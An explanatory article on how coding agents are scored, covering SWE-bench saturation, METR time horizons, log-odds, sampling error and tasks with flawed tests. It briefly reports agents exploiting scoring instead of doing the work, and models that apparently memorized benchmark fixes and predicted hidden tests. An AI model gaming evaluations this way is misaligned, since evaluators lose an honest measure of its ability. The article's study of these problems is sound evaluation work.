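# Benchmark Saturation, Hard Tasks and the Measurement of Progress in Coding Agents

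## What is measured when a coding agent is scored

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, reading files, running commands, editing code and submitting a result. Developers and outside evaluators compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with scoring rules. Once the best agents pass nearly every task that correct work can pass, their scores cluster just below the ceiling and no longer distinguish one agent from another, which researchers call saturation. Evaluators have also built measures with no fixed maximum, which can give a very different impression of the same models.

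Two models from the developer Anthropic show how large the differences are. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Neither is still among the leading models. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in the research institute's model catalogue, ranks the newer one 37th of 240. But several groups scored both, which makes them convenient to compare.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real software. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reported 80.8%. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to pass with a stated probability, usually 50%. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes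 (11 hours 59 minutes). The matching value for Opus 4.5 is about 293 minutes, so the newer model's horizon is almost two and a half times as long.

(Other figures for the same models are in circulation. METR (2026), announcing the current version of its task suite in January, gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, up from 289 on the older suite. In early March METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.)

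METR also reports a stricter horizon, at 80% predicted success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the older suite. METR's March analysis implies a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, but on a different suite, so the ratio between the two is only rough. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single estimate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Claude Opus 4.5* lists an ECI of 152 for Opus 4.5 and 156 for Opus 4.6.

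| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, developer's runs | 80.9% | 80.8% | Anthropic |
| SWE-bench Verified, outside runs | 77% | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.8% | 65.4% | Anthropic |
| ECI | 152 | 156 | Epoch AI |
| 50% time horizon | about 293 min | 719 min | METR |
| 80% time horizon | 27 min (older suite) | a little over 60 min | The Decoder; METR |

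Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 amounts to about three and a half months of progress at the frontier. SWE-bench Verified shows no gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that if the time horizon measured ability directly, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than the whole advance from the beginning of the field to Opus 4.5. The arithmetic is right, since the horizon took all the years up to Opus 4.5 to reach 293 minutes and then gained 426 in ten weeks.

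### From a run to a score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that human engineers checked for solvability on behalf of OpenAI. For each task, the agent receives a problem report from a real software project and the code as it stood before the project's developers addressed the problem. The agent then submits a patch (a set of changes), which is run against automatic tests the agent has not seen. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of tests, both taken from the original developers' change. Tests in the first group failed on the old code and must now pass, while tests in the second passed on the old code and must still pass. A patch that fails any test in either group fails the task.

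One attempt by one agent at one task is a run. Runs differ, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, and an early choice about which file to open can send the whole attempt down another path. So it makes sense to think of each task as having a per-task success probability: the chance that a given agent passes that task on a single run. Write p₁ for this chance on the first task, p₂ on the second, and so on up to the Nth. The headline score, or pass rate, estimates their plain average:

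score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on each of the 500 tasks 25 times, for a total of 12,500 runs. The reported score of 80.84% corresponds to 10,105 passes. Each task accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so the gap between the two Opus models (80.90% against 80.84%) is less than a third of one task.

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.06 points. Opus 4.5 had only five runs per task. If every task had the same success probability, the worst case for noise, the standard error of its score on these 500 tasks would be about 0.8 points. The actual error is lower because agents nearly always pass many tasks and nearly always fail others, but the gap is still too small to be meaningful.

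The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. On a suite of ten tasks, an agent that always passes eight and never passes the other two averages 80%, and so does an agent with an 80% chance of passing each task. Someone who can retry failed tasks would much prefer the second agent, but someone who needs to know in advance which tasks are safe to hand over would prefer the first. Two agents with equal scores may also pass different tasks.

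### The model is only part of the agent

A coding agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that runs the loop around the model (many authors call it a "harness"). The scaffold supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the model's commands, and determines what happens after an error. Gorinova and colleagues collected the public results of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where agents do ordinary command-line work such as debugging and configuration. Across nine scaffolds, the model's scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%. That 21.8-point range is nearly four times the 5.6-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench results.

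Settings also affect the score. Anthropic's models have an effort setting that controls how much text the model generates while working on a problem. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort. A pass rate therefore measures the combination of a model, a scaffold and their settings.

This matters for the flat SWE-bench result because Anthropic tested its two models differently. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts), whereas Opus 4.6 ran with adaptive thinking at maximum effort. The mismatch probably matters little, because Opus 4.5 scored 80.6% with thinking turned on. But when Anthropic added a paragraph to the prompt telling Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and to write its own tests first, its score rose to 81.4%. The added paragraph changed the score more than switching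 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 did. Epoch AI's separate runs show a two-point gain between the models, so "little change" is a safer description than "no change".

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A pass rate counts every task equally and does not show how hard the tasks are. To measure difficulty, METR grades tasks by human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to just under 30 hours. In one of the longer tasks, described in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), human programmers took about eight hours to speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

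METR gets these times by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. When nobody has produced a usable time, METR relies on estimates, as it does for most long tasks. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five.

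Each agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cases where the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes humans. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that the AI is usually much faster when it succeeds. A horizon of 12 hours therefore does not mean that the agent can work unattended for 12 hours, though people often read it that way. The human in the comparison is a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and who will be slower than a colleague with years on the same code.

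The time a task takes people is a decent but imperfect guide to how hard it is for agents. METR examined GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed around a third of them on every run, failed around a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and a 50% success rate at a given length is an average across easy, impossible and uncertain tasks rather than the agent's chance of passing each one.

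The horizons themselves are very uncertain. Lee cites METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range is roughly METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. The newer model probably has the longer horizon, but it is much less certain that its horizon is two and a half times as long.

### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward unit for comparing agents that already succeed most of the time. Moving from 50% to 53% barely changes how often an agent fails. Moving from 95% to 98% cuts its failures from five in a hundred to two. Log-odds are a way of writing the same probabilities that treats the latter as the larger step. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

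log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Percentage points gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1.0 | 23 |
| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.9 | 3 |

Each row is about one log-odds unit above the last, so the odds multiply by about 2.7 at each step, while the gain in percentage points shrinks from 23 to 3. The values are symmetric around 50%, with 27% at −1.0 and 12% at −2.0. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, since 100% would be infinitely far up. Both METR's success curve and the ECI use this conversion.

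Converting a headline score to log-odds can give a different result from converting each task's pass rate and then averaging. An agent with a 50% chance on one task and a 98% chance on another has an average pass rate of 74%, and the log-odds of 74% are about 1.0. Averaging the two tasks' log-odds gives about 1.9.

### Order and distance

Lewis uses a school exam to show that the percentage gap between two scores depends on the choice of questions. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. If the examiner adds ten easy questions that both pupils answer correctly, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20, and her lead falls to 14%. If the examiner instead removes four questions from the original test that both answered correctly, the scores become 2 and 0 out of 6, and her lead can't be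 expressed as a percentage. The pupils' abilities and their ranking are the same in all three cases.

An ordinal scale supports only conclusions about order. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number also mean equal differences in the thing measured. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Statements about "twice as much" need a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as length or elapsed time. Claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady compare the sizes of gains in ability, so they need at least an interval scale. It is disputed whether any measure of coding agents provides one.

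Minutes of human time give ratios between task lengths: a 719-minute task is about two and a half times as long as a 293-minute one. Treating this as a ratio between abilities requires the further assumption that ability grows in proportion to task length, which timing human programmers does not establish.

The order of the models is easier to defend, though not entirely safe. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Anthropic reported 62.3% for Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at high effort, so which model ranks higher depends on the effort setting. On the coding measures, Opus 4.6 ranks higher everywhere except in Anthropic's SWE-bench runs, where it scored 80.84% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.90%. Because of that exception, rescaling alone cannot reconcile the measures. Converting scores to log-odds, or to any other scale that keeps their order, can magnify a small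 gain such as the two points in Epoch AI's runs, but it cannot turn a slight decrease into a gain.

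## Benchmark ceilings and why gains shrink near them

No agent can score above 100%, so the room for further gains shrinks as scores approach that limit. Scores can also stop climbing for other reasons, though people tend to call a benchmark saturated whenever its best scores level off. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a benchmark as saturated only if its top models' scores are both close to the ceiling and too similar to tell the models apart reliably. They call a benchmark stagnated if its top models are bunched together at, say, 40%, where a better model could still score clearly higher than the rest.

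Models that had mastered a skill would saturate a benchmark whose tasks covered it well. But models can also bunch near the top because the tasks come from the easier part of the skill, or because they saw the answers during training, so saturation alone does not show mastery. It also differs from human-level performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. Saturation is also different from a slowdown in AI, because if models had stopped improving, their scores would flatten on harder benchmarks too.

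### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that runs from 0 to 1. For each benchmark they took the five highest published scores and compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is far smaller than the noise, and about 0.02 when the gap is twice the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error of that difference at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

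They applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Twenty-nine (48%) had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share with high saturation was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but that trend is not statistically significant by itself.

Several precautions that benchmark designers take made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, so that comparison is weak. Free-form answers did no better than multiple choice, and varied wording did no better than templated questions. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, mainly because they were newer. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. When Akhtar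 and colleagues included all the features in one regression, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

The figure of 29 is much less trustworthy than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of test items grows, but they replaced that number with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. In effect, they treated the 500 problems of MATH-500 as about 22. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which they class as low. When they tried the ordinary formula on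 the whole collection, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a benchmark near its true limit from one where models have stalled well below it. LiveBench has an index value of 0.99 even though its top models score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves interpret that as stagnation.

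### Equal steps on a bounded scale

Suppose an agent improves in equal steps of one log-odds unit, each multiplying its odds of success by about 2.7. The table shows its progress from a pass rate of 2% to 98%, with the other columns calculated from unrounded values.

| Pass rate before and after | Points gained | Fall in failure rate | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
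| 2% to 5% | 3 | 3% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 5% to 12% | 7 | 8% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 12% to 27% | 15 | 17% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 27% to 50% | 23 | 32% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% to 73% | 23 | 46% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 73% to 88% | 15 | 56% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 7 | 60% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 95% to 98% | 3 | 62% | 1.0 | 2.7 |

From 50% upwards, progress appears to fade when measured in percentage points, because each step adds fewer points than the one before. It appears to pick up slightly when measured by failure rate, because each step removes a larger share of the remaining failures. Each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

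Which description is more useful depends on what the agent is for. Percentage points are the right measure for a team that repairs every failure by hand, because raising the pass rate from 50% to 73% saves it 23 repairs per hundred tasks, while raising it from 95% to 98% saves only three. A team that wants to leave the agent alone until something breaks will care more about the second improvement, which reduces failures from one in every 21 tasks to one in every 56.

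Gains also shrink near zero. Going from 2% to 5% adds only three points and barely changes the failure rate, although the agent now succeeds more than twice as often. The four middle steps account for 76 of the 96 points between the first row and the last. A steadily improving agent's score would therefore rise slowly for a long time, then quickly, and then level off.

Guessing scores well above zero on multiple-choice tests. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores 25% and the early model GPT-2 scored 32.4%. Guessing scores almost nothing on tasks like those in SWE-bench, where the agent has to write a working patch.

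The ceiling can also be lower than 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That gain removed 28% of the failures if the ceiling is 100%, but 54% of the avoidable failures if the ceiling is 93.5%. Converting scores to odds is just as sensitive to the assumed ceiling, so the reliability of a log-odds figure near the top depends on how accurately the ceiling is estimated.

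### SWE-bench from 2% to 97%

Scores on the SWE-bench family now span almost the whole range in the table. For October 2023, when SWE-bench came out, the benchmark-tracking site Codesota lists 1.96% for Anthropic's Claude 2, run as a bare language model rather than as an agent. A model one log-odds unit weaker would have scored about 0.7%, a difference few people would have noticed.

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 tasks selected from 1,699 of the original SWE-bench problems. Claude 2's score and the later scores therefore come from different sets of tasks.

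By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score had risen six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Scores then rose faster. Codesota lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April, and Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, shows the same model at 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on 1 September. It considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

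Progress over the slow six months was slow in log-odds as well as in percentage points, so the shape of a bounded scale does not explain it. One more log-odds unit would have taken the best score from 80.9% to 92%, an easily visible rise of 11 points. The best score actually rose by 0.35 of a unit over those six months, then by 1.7 units over the next five, up to Opus 5.

In a June 2026 list from the vendor Morph, six models from five developers scored between 80.4% and 80.9%, and four newer Anthropic models scored between 87.6% and 95.0%. The saturation index was 0.11. Without the four Anthropic models, the top five scores would have spanned 0.4 points and the index would have been above 0.99. The clustering near 81% was stagnation in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, and Anthropic's newer models ended it within months.

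Scores on SWE-bench Pro make a general slowdown in that period unlikely. Pro resembles Verified but is harder, with larger changes spread across several files and tasks from actively maintained projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The trade publication R&D World (2026) lists the same 80.3% score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, so the rise began around October 2025. A set of online notes titled *SWE-bench* gives 53.4% for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. So about 30 of the 57 points had been gained by the time OpenAI wrote that progress on Verified had slowed.

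Some of those 30 points may come from better scaffolds. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute overhauled its scaffold, test environments and limits on text length in February 2026, and the models it re-ran scored significantly higher. Its default chart now excludes results from before the change. When a historical curve mixes results from several scaffolds, some of the apparent improvement in the models comes from the software around them.

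### The same models on both benchmarks

If log-odds removed the distortion caused by floors and ceilings, the log-odds gap between two models should be about the same on Verified as on Pro. We can check this because Anthropic has published scores on both benchmarks for several models. Two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, scored higher on Verified than Opus 4.8 and lower than Opus 5.

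| Older and newer model | Verified | Pro | Points gained (Verified, Pro) | Log-odds gained (Verified, Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 80.8% to 93.9% | 53.4% to 77.8% | 13.1, 24.4 | 1.30, 1.12 |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 88.6% to 96.0% | 69.2% to 79.2% | 7.4, 10.0 | 1.13, 0.53 |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 | 95.0% to 96.0% | 80.0% to 79.2% | 1.0, −0.8 | 0.23, −0.05 |

The conversion to log-odds works well for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The gain on Pro is nearly twice the gain on Verified in points, but the two are close in log-odds, so most of the apparent difference came from where the scores sat on the curve. The conversion makes the agreement worse for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Their gains are fairly similar in points, but in log-odds the gain on Verified is more than twice the gain on Pro. Fable 5 and Opus 5 rank in a different order on the two benchmarks, and no rescaling can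 change that.

Opus 5 may have improved more on Verified-style tasks than on Pro-style tasks, and exposure to Verified's solutions in training could produce the same difference in scores. But two benchmarks can also show different gains when a model has improved by the same amount on every task. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance at every task in one suite, and in another a 95% chance at half the tasks and a 5% chance at the other half. It would average 50% on both. If its log-odds of success rose by one on every task, its score on the first suite would rise to 73%. On the second, the easy half would rise to 98% and the hard half to 12%, for an average of only 55%. Converted back to log-odds, the gain in average score would be 1.0 on the first suite and 0.2 on the second.

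A smaller log-odds gain on Pro might only mean that Pro's remaining tasks vary more in difficulty. Statisticians account for this with item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty along with each model's ability, but it requires results for individual tasks, and published averages don't include them.

Pro's ceiling is also uncertain, because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If the highest achievable score on Pro were 85%, the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would be 1.14 units, almost exactly the gain on Verified. But that ceiling would also raise the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to 1.86, well above the 1.30 on Verified, so no single ceiling for Pro makes the two benchmarks agree on both gains.

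### Sampling error and small leads

Any set of tasks is a sample of the work that its designers could have included. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, with one run at each, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 0.8 points calculated earlier for Opus 4.5 covered only random variation between runs, averaged over five attempts at the same 500 tasks. The 1.8 points also include variation from which tasks ended up in the suite, which running the same tasks again doesn't remove.

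The uncertainty is larger when two models are compared. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to reach about five points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 12,000 tasks. Morph advises treating differences of less than about a point on Verified as noise, but that threshold is, if anything, too low.

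Near the ceiling, the standard error shrinks, but so do the gaps between models. The three leading models on Vals AI's final list scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, or 485, 482 and 481 of 500 tasks. Assuming independent errors, the standard error of the difference between first and third is about 1.1 points, larger than the 0.8-point gap. Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies the remaining noise, since a one-point error shifts the log-odds by 0.04 at 50% but by about 0.26 at 96%. Under the same assumption, the mismatch between Verified and Pro for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is about two standard errors, so luck is a possible but not very likely explanation.

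A lead larger than the sampling error can still mislead. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, a gap of more than two standard errors. A personal note titled *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that the published 64.3% included problems that Anthropic's checks had flagged as possibly memorised.

Five points is too strict a threshold when both models have attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference in their scores, so an evaluator can use a paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose model A passes 405 of 500 tasks and model B passes 400, with 25 passed only by A and 20 only by B. The standard error of the difference is then about √45 / 500, or 1.3 points. This is roughly half of what the independent calculation gives, but still larger than A's one-point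 lead.

With a single run per task, a one-point lead for A over B on 500 tasks can't be statistically significant, even in a paired comparison. In the best case for A, B passed nothing that A failed, so their results differ on exactly five tasks and A passed all five. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16, which is more often than the usual significance threshold of one in 20. Running each task several times can help show whether A passes those five tasks reliably or happened to pass them once, but readers can only check this if the developer publishes results for each task.

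## The hard and flawed tasks that remain unsolved

How a benchmark's score rises over time depends on how many of its tasks lie at each level of difficulty. If an agent passes every task up to a certain difficulty and fails everything harder, its score is the share of tasks up to that level. When the tasks are all about equally hard, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. When they are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, the score rises steadily. When most are easy and a minority are much harder, the score rises quickly at first and then slowly, because the agent has to improve a great deal to pass each of the last few tasks. Real agents fail some easy tasks and pass some hard ones, which smooths these curves without changing their general shape.

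Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified look roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* assumed this shape and estimated the lengths from the timestamps of the original developers' code changes, correcting for pauses.

A separate set of estimates fits the same shape fairly well. When OpenAI built the benchmark, annotators judged how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Vals AI counts 194 tasks under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and three above that. A lognormal curve that matches the shares under 15 minutes and under an hour has a median of 19 minutes and predicts about one task over four hours. Four broad bands are a weak test of the shape, but the curve is good enough to show what it implies for an agent that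 passes everything up to a given length:

| Longest task the agent can do | Predicted score | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 3% | |
| 7.5 minutes | 14% | 11 |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 25 |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 31 |
| 1 hour | 91% | 21 |
| 2 hours | 98% | 7 |
| 4 hours | 99.8% | 1 |

If the length of task an agent can complete doubles at regular intervals, its score follows a symmetric S-curve, taking as long to rise from 50% to 98% as from 2% to 50%. A slower second half would mean either that progress had slowed or that something other than length made the remaining tasks hard.

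### A worked example with two groups of tasks

Suppose a suite has 400 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and a developer replaces agent A with a better agent, B.

| | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Overall score | Hard tasks among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 380 (95%) | 20 (20%) | 80.0% | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Agent B | 392 (98%) | 40 (40%) | 86.4% | 60 of 68 (88%) |

Success on the hard tasks doubles, but the overall score rises by only 6.4 points. These tasks make up a fifth of the suite, so a 20-point gain on them adds four points to the total.

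B fails fewer hard tasks than A, but hard tasks make up a larger share of its failures. Someone who reads B's failures could easily think it is worse than A at hard problems.

In log-odds, B improved almost equally on the hard tasks (0.98) and the easy ones (0.95), so "doubled" overstates how lopsided the improvement is. The overall score gained only 0.46 because averaging easy and hard tasks together hides part of the gain. A perfect record on the easy tasks would now add only 1.6 points, and the other 12 have to come from the hard ones.

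### SWE-bench Verified by human time

SWE-bench Verified has a much smaller hard group than this example, with only 9% of its tasks estimated to take a person more than an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the original fixes changed an average of five lines of code in the shortest time band, 14 in the next, and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. It also cites an Amazon analysis that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

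The selection process for Verified favoured small, self-contained fixes. *SWE-Bench Verified real-world SWE tasks* (2024) calculates that 14.2% of Verified's tasks require changes to more than one file, compared with 24.9% in the full SWE-bench test set and about half in its training set.

Vals AI publishes results for each time band, all obtained with the same simple scaffold. The table includes four Anthropic models and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

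| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 90% | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 75% | 88% | 97% | 95% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 43% | 74% | 90% | 100% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 76.4% | 78.2% | 88.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

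Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, success on the one-to-four-hour tasks rose by 31 points while the overall score rose by about 10, which is the pattern in the worked example. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had nearly the same overall score, and their results on the one-to-four-hour tasks also differed by only one task.

But most of the failures were on shorter tasks. Opus 4.5 failed 118 tasks, 90 of which annotators had estimated would take under an hour. DeepSeek's model passed all 45 tasks with estimates above an hour and failed 18 shorter ones, so the expected amount of work doesn't explain why those 18 remained unsolved.

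Part of the explanation may be that the estimates are too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers attempt four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to recalibrate the whole set, and the engineers may not have known the code as well as the annotators assumed. Even so, a task with a short estimate is not necessarily easy or fair.

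### Why a task stays unsolved

An agent may fail a task because the task is hard and the agent can't produce a correct solution, or because the task is flawed and its tests reject correct solutions. In other cases, the agent can solve the task but not reliably, so the result of a single run depends largely on luck.

These failures look identical in a headline score. Suppose an agent always passes 370 of 500 tasks, passes another 60 half the time, and never passes the remaining 70, of which 40 are hard and 30 are flawed. Its average score is 80%. If a new version passes the 60 unreliable tasks every time, the score rises to 86%, even though the agent still can't solve any of the tasks it never passed before. Solving all 40 hard tasks as well would raise the score to 94%, the highest it could reach with correct solutions.

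Repeated runs show which tasks the agent passes only some of the time, but they don't distinguish hard tasks from flawed ones, since the agent fails both every time. Someone has to read the task, its tests and the rejected solutions to tell the two apart.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs of the benchmark. The model sometimes passed some of these tasks and never passed the others. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

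In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the problem report didn't mention. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with another function name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the problem report didn't describe. One of these comes from a code change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

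If no correct solution could pass any of the 82 tasks, the effective ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, which would put the ceiling at 90% or higher. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to the rest. OpenAI reviewed more tasks, with more reviewers on each, so its count deserves more weight. But both numbers depend on how much reviewers expect an engineer to infer from a vague report.

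Any estimate of an agent's ability from its score depends on the ceiling. Under the lognormal curve above, a score of 80.8% means an agent can do tasks of up to about 40 minutes if the ceiling is 100%, but up to about 87 minutes if it is 84%. The LessWrong commenter had used a more elaborate version of this calculation to convert SWE-bench scores into time horizons, but had held it back because the results could be almost anything without a known saturation point.

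### How models scored above the ceiling

Seventeen of the 88 entries on Vals AI's final leaderboard score above 83.6%. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI identified as having tests that reject correct solutions.

Agents can pass some of the flawed tests, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". An overly strict test rejects many correct solutions, but an agent may still pass by happening to choose the expected function name, perhaps because it follows the project's naming habits. Tests for unmentioned functionality are harder to pass by luck. Opus 5 must have passed at least 11 of the 26 tasks with that flaw, even if it passed all 56 of the other flawed tasks. A very thorough repair might cover the missing requirements, but a model that has memorized the original fix would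 pass much more easily.

There is direct evidence that models have memorized some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem report doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

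OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models on each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details the models should not have been able to give. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the problem report. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much.

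The probes show that models from three developers have memorized some of the tasks in Verified, but they don't measure how many passes depend on that memorization. A model may have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training.

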